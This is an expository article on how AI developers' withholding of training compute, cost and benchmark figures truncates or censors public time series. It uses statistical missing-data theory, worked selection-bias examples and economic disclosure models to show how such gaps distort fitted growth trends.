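# Truncated time series from undisclosed AI compute and benchmark data

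## What the public series measure and how they end

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence often begin with public records of past systems. An analyst plots a quantity such as the computation used to train each model against release dates, fits a line and extends it into the future. The commonly used records cover training compute, spending and benchmark scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Spending means either the cost of a single training run or a company's total spending. Benchmark scores measure how well a model does on a fixed set of test tasks. Since 2023, leading developers have withheld many of the figures behind these records, so some series now stop and others continue without the most advanced systems.

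### Who compiles the series

Much of the published work on training compute uses the databases of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the entry rules and a count of 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Epoch marks a model as notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. It calls a model a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Where a developer publishes its compute, Epoch copies the figure. Otherwise, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, its staff estimate compute from the hardware and training time, from the model's architecture and data or, if neither method is possible, from benchmark scores. The compute series therefore mixes reported and estimated values, and a model whose compute nobody can estimate is not counted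 among the ten largest, whatever its size.

Spending figures come from more scattered sources. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates training costs from a model of hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff expenses, because it found little public data on them. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* describes a second database, which covers company-level revenue, funding, staff counts and compute spending. Some company figures come from the press or from testimony. Epoch AI relied on reporting by The Information for its breakdown of Anthropic's costs in 2025. It also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

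A stock-market listing can change this abruptly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially and has put off its listing to 2027. Company totals like these also include the cost of serving customers, so they don't directly measure the cost of training.

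Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside evaluators run tests of their own. One of these evaluators, METR, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected systems and described a benchmark score, in essence, as

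Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε.

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, h is the benchmark and its version, p is the prompting, r is the compute budget for producing answers, j is the scoring procedure and ε is noise. Scores can rise over the years because any of these terms changes, but most forecasters want to know only about θ. The evidence is also narrow, since 52 of the 71 quantitative entries in the audit came from METR's time-horizon programme. Errors in that programme's tasks or methods would therefore affect most of the record.

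### From a series to a growth rate and a forecast

A trend fit is a line through the logarithm of a quantity:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t,

where C is compute or cost and t is time in years. The slope b gives growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b, and the doubling time is about 0.301/b years. The table applies these formulas to three published growth rates.

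| Series | Growth per year | Slope b | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute, AI models since 2010 | 4.4× | 0.64 | 5.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Training cost, most compute-intensive models since 2016 | 2.4× (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×) | 0.38 | 9.5 months | *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* |

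The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be twenty times larger. If the trend continues at fivefold yearly growth, a run that size would follow after log 20 / log 5 years, or about 1.9 years. Sixfold and fourfold growth, the ends of Epoch's interval, give 1.7 and 2.2 years. This interval doesn't account for larger runs that nobody has reported. The omission matters in practice because Costa found no compute estimate for any 2026 release in his sample of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

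Analysts often fit a trend to the running maximum (the highest value published up to each date) or to a small group of models near it, so the result depends heavily on a few systems. Epoch AI leaves the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its fit for frontier compute because most of their training compute went into simulating games. When they are included, the best fit shows a sudden slowdown in 2018 and recent growth of only 3.3 times a year.

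Percentage scores need different treatment because they cannot exceed 100. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and that its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Another gain that large would exceed the maximum. Forecasters may therefore fit the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the share of correct answers. Alternatively, they may use a scale without a fixed top, such as the time horizon or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

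### Cutoff, truncation, censoring and dropout

A cutoff is the point after which a developer's figures, or a whole series, are no longer public. Statisticians distinguish between the ways values can be missing after a cutoff, and these differences affect how an analyst can handle the missing values.

Data are truncated, in the strict sense, when cases beyond some limit are missing and uncounted. Epoch includes a model in its database only if there is reliable documentation that it exists. The database therefore omits any system that a developer trained, used internally and never mentioned, and outsiders cannot tell how many such systems there are.

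When data are censored, the analyst knows that a case exists but knows only that its value lies above or below some limit. For example, Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute bill between training, research and serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates from the prospectus that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

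Dropout occurs when a unit that analysts track stops reporting but still exists. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6.00×10²³ FLOP to the compilers of a transparency index in 2024 but gave them no figure a year later.

Most of the AI series that people call truncated are, strictly speaking, cases of dropout. GPT-4's existence, release date and benchmark scores are public, and only its compute is missing. An analyst can therefore count the gaps, date them and look for other evidence about the same models, which is impossible under true truncation, where outsiders don't know the missing models exist. In a study of Chinese compute trends, Epoch AI lacked compute values for some important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its researchers estimated 11 of the missing values from benchmark scores, a step that statisticians call imputation.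 The additions did not noticeably change the main results.

The public version of Anthropic's prospectus redacts the total for its compute commitments, so readers know the figure exists but can't easily estimate it. International Business Times UK, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), reported outside figures of at least $518 billion over a decade, from Reuters, and up to $807 billion, from MarketWatch. These figures rest on different documents and definitions, so the difference between them is not an ordinary margin of error.

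### How disclosure changed

Two OpenAI papers show fairly closely when the practice changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes the full calculation of training compute. The model had 174.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). Training took about six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass through the model, multiplied by three to include the backward pass used to adjust the parameters. The total, 3.14×10²³ FLOP, leaves out the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%.

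In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, along with its size, hardware and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. OpenAI plainly had the compute figure, since its report plots GPT-4's performance against training compute, on an axis scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. OpenAI had fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c to smaller models, where L is the prediction error and C is training compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's final error accurately. A reader can recover the exponent b and the floor c from the plot, but not the compute in FLOP. Epoch AI bases its estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reporting about hardware and training time, and gives it the lowest of three confidence grades, "Speculative", which allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is roughly two years of growth.

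The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, provides evidence on the wider industry. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40.69 and concluded that the earlier progress had reversed. The fall is hard to attribute to company behaviour alone, because the indicators and the set of companies also changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports and used them to publish new information. Only 7 did so in 2025, and the researchers compiled the other 6 reports mainly from public sources. Mistral, which lost 37 points, was among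 the companies that stopped submitting reports, but Meta lost 29 points even though it submitted one.

The scores within the 2025 edition can be read without comparing years, and they are more relevant to forecasting. Wan and colleagues found training data and training compute to be among the most opaque subjects. On the 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, which suggests that extensive disclosure is feasible for at least some companies, though IBM does not compete at the frontier as those three developers do.

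Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open training code as did not. Stanford HAI takes its model data from Epoch, so the two organisations' counts are not independent, and it notes that the data are not a census.

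In the same survey, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, during which the leading laboratories stopped reporting them. Stanford HAI says the flat line is "likely understating actual growth". Training compute, which outsiders can still estimate, kept rising over the same years. Actual growth in parameter counts may also have slowed, since developers can use additional compute to train on more data instead of building a larger model. Outsiders cannot tell from the public series how much of the plateau is real.

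### Four ways a series ends

A developer may stop publishing a figure for a model it still sells, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it may never release a model at all. Analysts can list an unreleased model with missing values if the developer has announced it. Otherwise the model is missing from the list entirely, which is truncation.

Other series end because of problems with the test itself. Benchmark organisers may retire a test because they find faults in it or because its questions have leaked into training data. A test may also saturate, meaning that leading models score too close to full marks for it to distinguish between them. A replacement test does not directly continue the old series. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, to see whether the new scores were the old ones plus a constant, which would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 on the logit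 scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, so the link between the two tests depends on which scale the analyst chooses. Finally, an evaluator may lack tasks hard enough to measure the strongest systems, as has happened with METR's time horizons.

Withholding a figure and holding back a model are decisions about disclosure, whereas saturation and measurement ceilings would occur even if every developer published everything. But a benchmark saturates because scores are high, so its end is still an informative cutoff, meaning one whose occurrence or timing depends on the values that are then hidden. In this case, the analyst at least knows the rule, which is that abilities beyond the top of the scale are censored.

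When a developer stops disclosing figures, outsiders do not know why. The company may have hidden a figure because it was unusually large, or it may have adopted a general policy on a date that had nothing to do with any particular model. Costa judged the gaps in public compute data "unlikely to be ignorable" because 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample lack an estimate, while none of the 35 open-weight systems do, since anyone can download their parameters. This shows that disclosure varies with the type of model, but not whether the missing values among closed models are higher or lower than the trend would predict, which is what a forecaster needs to know. If the hidden values follow the earlier trend, the cutoff mainly reduces precision, but if they are consistently above or below it, the fitted growth rate is wrong, and more data from before the cutoff will not correct it.

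## How a missing end changes a fitted trend

A cutoff's effect on a fitted growth rate depends on why the later values are missing. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out when an analyst may ignore the process that removes values from a dataset, and statisticians still classify missing data using terms that grew out of it. A cutoff can harm a trend fit by leaving fewer points, changing which developers are in the sample, or removing values because of their size. An invented series with two developers shows how large each effect can be.

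### Rubin's classification

The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains three kinds of missing data with the example of a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random (MCAR), because the failure has nothing to do with the weights. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows the surface for every reading, the values are missing at random (MAR), because the gaps among readings on the same surface occur by chance. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the values are missing not at random (MNAR), because the gaps depend on weights that nobody recorded.

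Published compute figures can go missing in the same ways. If a database lost a random tenth of its entries, the gaps would be MCAR. If large companies withheld compute figures for all their models, whatever their size, the gaps would be MAR, because outsiders know which company made each model. The gaps would also be MAR if a developer stopped reporting because its last published run passed some threshold, since the figure that triggered the decision is public. A gap is MNAR when a developer withholds a figure because that figure is unusually large or small, and this is the only one of these cases that is an informative cutoff.

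Let y be the full list of compute values, published or not, let m be the pattern of gaps, and let g(m | y) be the probability of that pattern given those values.

- MCAR: g(m | y) is the same for every possible y.
- MAR: g(m | y) is the same for any two lists that agree on the published values.
- MNAR: g(m | y) differs between some lists that agree on the published values and differ only in the hidden ones.

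Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that statisticians have used these terms in more ways than the textbooks suggest. Rubin's paper does not mention "missing completely at random"; he paired "missing at random" with a second condition, that the observed data be "observed at random". His definition of MAR also concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, whereas most later writers require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Even a complete dataset can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose that every developer has published its compute so far, but that each would have withheld any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The data are MAR on Rubin's definition because nothing is missing, but not on the stronger definition, because a larger run would have been withheld.

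Rubin showed that likelihood-based and Bayesian estimates can ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are MAR and the parameters of the disclosure process are "distinct" from those of the trend. Distinctness could fail if developers that plan faster growth also stop disclosing sooner, because the date of a cutoff would then be evidence about the growth rate. Missing data that meet both conditions are called ignorable, and Costa judges the gaps in public compute data unlikely to be ignorable in this sense. As Seaman and colleagues point out, the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and they are properties of the model that an analyst assumes. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the gaps are ignorable. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) reviews variants that later statisticians have proposed, but the three basic cases are enough for the examples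 below.

### Two developers with the same growth rate

In the invented series, a larger developer trains one leading model a year, with log₁₀ compute of 22 + 0.6t. A smaller developer follows 21 + 0.6t. Both series run from year t = 0 to t = 7. Each developer increases its compute about fourfold a year, and the smaller one always uses a tenth as much as the larger. The larger developer stops publishing after t = 4. The last column of the table gives the running maximum that an outsider could plot.

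| Year t | Larger developer | Smaller developer | Highest value published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 25.0 (hidden) | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 25.6 (hidden) | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 7 | 26.2 (hidden) | 25.2 | 25.2 |

The true growth rate is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year throughout, so any other fitted value comes from the cutoff or from the way the analyst handled it.

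### Loss of precision

Suppose first that an analyst studies only the larger developer, and that it went silent for reasons unrelated to its compute. Real values would scatter around the line, so let s be the typical size of that scatter (the residual spread). The five visible points still give the right slope on average, but the forecast is less certain. For a forecast at time t*, the standard error is

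s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where n is the number of points, tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. Under the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of the future value itself, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance from the data.

With all eight years, t̄ is 3.5 and the sum of squares is 42, so a forecast for t = 9 has a standard error of s√(1 + 0.125 + 0.72), or 1.36s. With only the first five years, t̄ is 2 and the sum of squares is 10, which gives s√(1 + 0.2 + 4.9), or 2.47s. Most of the increase comes from the last term, which grows because the forecast reaches five years past the final point instead of two and the data cover a shorter period.

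These numbers understate the practical loss, because an analyst must also estimate s from the same few points. A 95% interval allows for this with a multiplier of 2.45 for eight points and 3.18 for five. If the estimated spread is 0.2 orders of magnitude in both cases, the interval for t = 9 widens from a factor of 4.6 in either direction with eight points to a factor of 37 with five. At fourfold yearly growth, a factor of 37 is about 2.6 years of progress.

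The fitted slope stays unbiased only if the true trend is straight. Winship and Mare (1992) note in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* that when a sample is selected on a measured independent variable, here the date, ordinary regression remains unbiased as long as the model is correctly specified, with the same linear effect across the whole range. After a cutoff, the analyst cannot check this for the hidden years. If the larger developer's growth had halved to 0.3 after t = 4, its true value at t = 9 would be 25.9, whereas the fitted line gives 27.4. The forecast would be about 30 times too high, and the wide interval above would only just include the true value. Three more published years would probably have revealed the slowdown.

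### Change of composition

Analysts usually pool several developers in one fit. If an analyst fits a single line to everything published in the invented series, there are 13 points: five from the larger developer and eight from the smaller. The early years then contain both developers and the later years only the smaller one. The fitted slope is

b + d · Cov(t, G) / Var(t),

where b is the common growth rate of 0.6, d is the gap of 1.0 between the two lines, and G equals 1 for the larger developer's entries and 0 for the smaller one's. Because the larger developer's entries all come early, the covariance is negative, and the second term works out at −0.08. The slope falls to 0.52, or 3.3-fold yearly growth instead of 4.0-fold, though neither developer slowed down. If an analyst extends the pooled line to t = 9, it gives 26.3, which is slightly below the smaller developer's true value of 26.4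 and about twelve times below the larger one's.

The size of the error depends on the gap between developers. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the pooled slope would be 0.44, or 2.8-fold growth a year. Which developer stops disclosing determines the direction of the error. If the smaller one stopped after t = 4 and the larger one continued, the pooled slope would rise to 0.68, an apparent growth of 4.8-fold a year. The industry therefore seems to accelerate when developers that train small models stop disclosing.

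Winship and Mare describe a precedent from social statistics, their own study of employment among young American men who had left school. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, a growing share of young men stayed in school, especially among black youths, and those who stayed tended to have better job prospects. The out-of-school group therefore lost more and more of its most employable members, which partly explains why its employment rate fell. This change also explained some of the widening gap between the measured employment rates of black and white youths.

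The missing values in the invented series are MAR, because disclosure depends on the developer and the date, and both are known. If the analyst gives each developer its own intercept and fits one common slope, that slope is exactly 0.6. The pooled fit failed because it left out the developer's identity. Assuming MAR therefore helps only if the model includes the information that explains the gaps.

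Even with separate intercepts, all the evidence about the slope after t = 4 comes from the smaller developer, and the method assumes that the larger one kept the same pace. If the larger developer had accelerated to 0.9 a year, the published values would be identical and the fit would still return 0.6.

A missing end affects a running maximum more sharply than it affects the pooled line. In the table, the published maximum stays at 24.4 for a year, rises by 0.2 in the next, and then returns to its old pace. An analyst who used the last two years of data at t = 6 would calculate growth of only 1.3-fold a year. The stall lasts d/b years, or about 20 months in this series, until the smaller developer passes the last value that the larger one published. After that, the published maximum has the right slope but is too low by a factor of ten. A line fitted to all eight values of the maximum has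 a slope of 0.44, or 2.7-fold growth a year, and its forecast for t = 9 is about 17 times too low.

If no other developer comes close to the last published value, the plateau continues. A running maximum cannot fall, so plotting one through a period when developers publish no figures treats every missing figure as evidence of no progress. The flat line that Stanford HAI found in published parameter counts may partly be such a plateau.

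### Selection on the value

A correction for composition does not help if developers withhold values because of their size. To see the effect in isolation, suppose that the larger developer now trains many models a year, and that their log compute is normally distributed around its line a + bt with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that no value above a fixed limit c ever becomes public. The mean of the values that outsiders can see is then

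a + bt − σφ(z)/Φ(z), with z = (c − a − bt)/σ.

The number z is how far the line lies below the limit, in units of σ. Φ(z) is the share of models that fall below the limit, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is called the inverse Mills ratio. The econometrics chapter *Censoring and Selection* derives the same expression for values hidden below a limit, where the correction is added instead of subtracted.

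When the line is far below the limit, z is large, the ratio is close to zero and almost nothing is missing. As the line approaches the limit, the most compute-intensive models disappear first, which pulls the visible mean below the line. With σ = 0.5, the correction is 0.14 when the line is one σ below the limit and 0.76 when it is one σ above. Between these points, the line rises by 1.0 but the visible mean rises by only 0.38. At 0.6 a year, the line's rise takes 20 months, during which fourfold yearly growth looks like 1.7-fold growth.

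The next table applies the formula to the larger developer's line, with the limit at 25, or 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Year t | True mean | Share of models below the limit | Visible mean | Rise in visible mean over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.8 | 99% | 23.79 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 88% | 24.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 50% | 24.60 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 25.6 | 12% | 24.76 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 26.2 | 0.8% | 24.83 | 0.08 |

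The visible series bends smoothly towards the limit without breaking off, so an analyst who didn't know about the limit could easily mistake the curve for a real slowdown. By t = 6, the curve would be based on about one model in eight.

UCLA's *truncated regression*, a guide to fitting such data, notes that truncation also reduces the variance of the outcome. Under the normal model, truncation reduces the slope of the visible mean and the variance by the same factor, so the slope at any moment is b multiplied by the ratio of the visible variance to σ². When the line is exactly at the limit, this ratio is 0.36, so the visible slope is 0.22 and the visible standard deviation is 0.30 instead of 0.5.

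Winship and Mare illustrate the same bias with a sample of people who earn less than $15,000. Well-educated people enter this sample only if they earn unusually little for their schooling, so education seems to raise income less than it does. Time in the compute example corresponds to education here. With one explanatory variable, the bias always flattens the line, but Winship and Mare warn that in models with several variables it can shift individual coefficients in either direction.

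An analyst who knows that the hidden models exist can reduce the error a little by recording each one at the limit. At t = 5 this raises the visible mean from 24.60 to 24.80, against a true value of 25.0, but the slope is still too low. *Censoring and Selection* gives a formula, due to Greene, for such data. If the explanatory variables are normally distributed, the least-squares slope equals the true slope multiplied by 1 − π, where π is the share of values at the limit. If 30% of the entries sat at the limit, a slope of 0.6 would become 0.42. The formula is only a rough guide for a time series, because evenly spaced years are not normally distributed. The chapter suggests that analysts may tolerate an expected bias below 5% but should consider a correction once about 10% of the values are censored. The share of closed models without a compute estimate in Costa's sample is far above either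 figure, though nobody has established that a limit on size explains those gaps.

A real developer probably would not follow an exact limit, but it might become less willing to publish as a run gets larger. Winship and Mare call this incidental selection, and it produces similar biases. *Censoring and Selection* treats the decision to publish as depending on known factors and an unobserved one, u. The visible mean then differs from the true line by ρλ, where λ is the inverse Mills ratio for the probability of publication and ρ measures how strongly u is related to the model's deviation from the trend. If the two are unrelated, ρ is zero and the visible values follow the line.

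A selection effect that stays equally strong over time also leaves the slope unchanged. Suppose the limit rises at the same rate as the trend, so that the developer always hides the larger half of its models. With σ = 0.5, the visible mean is 0.40 too low every year. An analyst would find the correct growth rate, but would underestimate the level by a factor of 2.5 and predict each milestone about eight months late. The estimated growth rate is wrong when the strength of the selection changes. Corrections such as selection models and bounds therefore need assumptions about the disclosure rule, and quite different rules can fit the same published values equally well.

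### When weak results are hidden

Developers may also prefer to publish their strong results, which can make growth look too fast. Suppose everything is public up to t = 4, but from t = 5 the larger developer releases only values above its trend line. With σ = 0.5, the mean of the published values is correct for the first five years and 0.40 too high for the last three. A line through the eight yearly means has a slope of 0.67, so fourfold growth appears as 4.7-fold growth. By t = 9, the forecast is too high by a factor of 3.5. The same calculation applies to any score on a scale with no upper limit.

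Growth does not look too fast whenever weak results are missing, however. With a fixed floor below which nothing is ever published, the visible mean is

a + bt + σφ(z)/Φ(−z),

with z defined as before and c now the floor. The correction is largest at the start, when only exceptional models clear the floor, and it shrinks as the line rises past it. The early values are too high and the later ones nearly right, so a fixed floor flattens the slope just as a fixed ceiling does. The visible mean again rises by 0.38 while the true line climbs from one σ below the floor to one σ above.

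The filter exaggerates growth only if it becomes stricter relative to the trend. This can happen because the hiding begins late, as in the example, or because the floor rises faster than the trend line. Publishing only results that beat every rival could have this effect if competition intensified. A database's entry rules, such as Epoch AI's criteria for notable models, can also act partly as a floor. An analyst who suspects that weak results are missing therefore needs to know when the filter began and whether it has tightened before concluding that growth is overstated.

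### When developers choose compute in the light of their algorithms

Selection can distort a trend even when every value is public. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines estimates of how quickly training methods improve. The best-known estimates come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a model's prediction error to its parameter count, training dataset size and calendar year. If error falls over the years for models and datasets of the same size, the study attributes the improvement to better algorithms. Its stated limitations include a scarcity of high-quality data and the possibility that researchers adopted more favourable ways of evaluating their models over time.

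Whitfill objected to the assumption that algorithm quality depends only on the year. This would rule out one laboratory having better methods than another at the same date. He therefore added a hidden quality term, ε, which varies between laboratories within a year. For simplicity he considered dataset size alone, treating the number of parameters as unlimited and the irreducible error as zero. The equation becomes

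ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year·Y − βε,

where L is the prediction error, B is a constant, D is dataset size, Y is the number of years since the start and β measures how much extra data helps. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β, which converts a year of improvement into the growth in data that would have had the same effect.

An analyst cannot observe ε and leaves it out. This does not bias the estimates if ε is unrelated to dataset size, but laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after testing their algorithms in smaller experiments. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the improvement from algorithms to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. The opposite correlation makes it look too fast. Whitfill proved that the error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress always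 has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε, provided that datasets have grown over time, that both extra data and later years improve results, and that the covariance is not too strongly negative.

He estimated the size of the error with simulations that used the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and β at 0.37, then ran 1,000 simulations at each level of correlation, drawing new random values for the hidden quality each time. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93% a year when it was −0.5.

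The errors are unequal because of the formula behind them. If g is the true rate, k is the yearly growth of ln D, C is the covariance between ln D and ε, and R is the variance of ln D that remains after its time trend is removed, the error is

−(g + k) · C / (R + C).

A negative C shrinks the denominator and enlarges the error, whereas a positive C does the reverse.

Whitfill warns readers not to take the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend heavily on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume. He also says the sign of the correlation is hard to know. Firms with strong data engineering may have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms. But a firm with better algorithms may be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data, and so have little reason to use more.

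Whitfill compares the 2024 study's estimate of β from historical data, about 0.04, with the estimate from experiments that hold algorithms fixed, about 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that the study overstates algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. His simulation suggests that selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the two simulated results are put into his formulas, a correlation of −0.5 lowers the estimate of β from 0.37 only to about 0.28. For the estimate to fall to 0.04, hidden quality would have to vary more, or be more closely tied to dataset size, than the simulation assumed.

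This problem differs from a missing end because it would remain if every developer published everything. A cutoff can add to it, since a regression of performance on compute must leave out any model that lacks either figure. Costa's audit therefore records how often different measurements overlap as well as how often each one is available.

Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using historical data in which an outside event changed compute but not algorithm quality. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own statistical estimates more directly by looking for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. This avoids fitting one equation to all developers, but if the developer with the largest savings keeps its compute secret, it will be missing from the comparison.

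## Why developers stop publishing figures

Outsiders cannot tell whether unpublished figures lie above or below the earlier trend, but they can ask what a developer would gain by withholding them. Economists have studied such decisions since around 1980 with models of voluntary disclosure, in which a firm privately learns a figure and decides whether to publish it. In the basic models, the firm may withhold the figure but cannot lie about it, for example because auditors or courts would catch the lie.

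### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and cannot put a false label on the box. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the box holds the fewest apples the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number.

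Economists call this result unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an observer will assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades. That lowers the average of the silent group to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and the process continues until only those with the lowest grades have no reason to.

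*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists four assumptions behind the result: investors know that the firm has the information, disclosure costs nothing, disclosures are credible, and both sides correctly anticipate each other's decisions.

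If all four assumptions held for AI developers, a missing compute figure would imply the lowest plausible value. Analysts do not interpret missing figures that way. Epoch AI, for example, tries to estimate GPT-4's compute instead of assuming the lowest plausible value. The best-known later models of disclosure each drop one of the assumptions, and they make different predictions about which figures disappear.

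### When publication has a cost

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, as Smith presents it, publishing costs the firm a fixed amount c, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. The firm publishes a value x only if x − c is at least what investors would pay for a silent firm. The threshold T for publication therefore satisfies

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T],

where the right-hand side is the average value of firms below the threshold. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that average is T/2 and the threshold is 2c. With a cost of 10, firms below 20 stay silent. With a cost of 30, the threshold rises to 60, so a firm with a value of 55 withholds a result that is better than average. At a cost of 50 or more, no firm publishes anything.

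In this example, the average published value is 50 when disclosure is free, 60 when it costs 10 and 80 when it costs 30, even though the underlying values are the same in all three cases. If competition made disclosure steadily more expensive, published results would improve faster than the underlying ones until publication stopped.

Competition alone is not enough to make a firm hide its best results. If disclosure does the same harm whatever the figure, the firm will stop publishing its weakest results first and its strongest last. It will publish a moderate figure and hide a very high one only if the harm from disclosure grows with the figure and, over some range, grows faster than the benefit.

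Whether disclosure hurts a firm depends on how rivals respond. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. Significant progress on a firm's own technology may lead rivals to produce less, which gives the firm a second reason to publish. Evidence of strong demand for a common product leads rivals to expand, so the firm may withhold it. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm discloses only moderate values, because very good news would provoke a damaging response. In a 1997 model by Clinch and Verrecchia, firms withhold both extremes, but this result requires that firms can sell negative quantities. If a developer withheld both extremes equally, the average trend would be unchanged, but the published values would vary too little and their running maximum would be too low.

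Publishing AI figures can discourage rivals or help them. A benchmark score shows how far ahead a developer is, which may discourage competitors as well as attract customers. A compute figure, or an account of what produced an improvement, can also help competitors catch up. This difference could explain why OpenAI published GPT-4's scores and withheld its compute. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's customers cared about performance but not about compute.

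### When outsiders cannot tell whether a figure exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In the version of his model that Smith teaches, a firm has no figure with probability p and cannot prove that it has none. Investors cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news, so they value it at a weighted average of the two. A firm with a poor figure can therefore hide among firms that have none.

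Suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If there is a one in five chance that the firm has no figure, a firm that has one will hide it if it is below about 31. If the chance is one in two, the threshold rises to about 41. The threshold never reaches the average of 50, so firms in Dye's model always hide disappointing results but never a lead. As the chance that the firm has no figure falls to zero, silence again proves the worst result.

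Dye's model does not fit the training compute of a released AI model, because the developer certainly has an estimate of it. Smith makes a similar point about companies in general, arguing that when managers clearly have the information, they are more likely to be silent because of a cost of disclosure. Dye's model fits benchmark scores better. When a launch announcement leaves out a test, the developer may have done badly on it or never run it, and outsiders usually can't tell which. They also can't tell how many training runs a developer abandoned before announcing a model.

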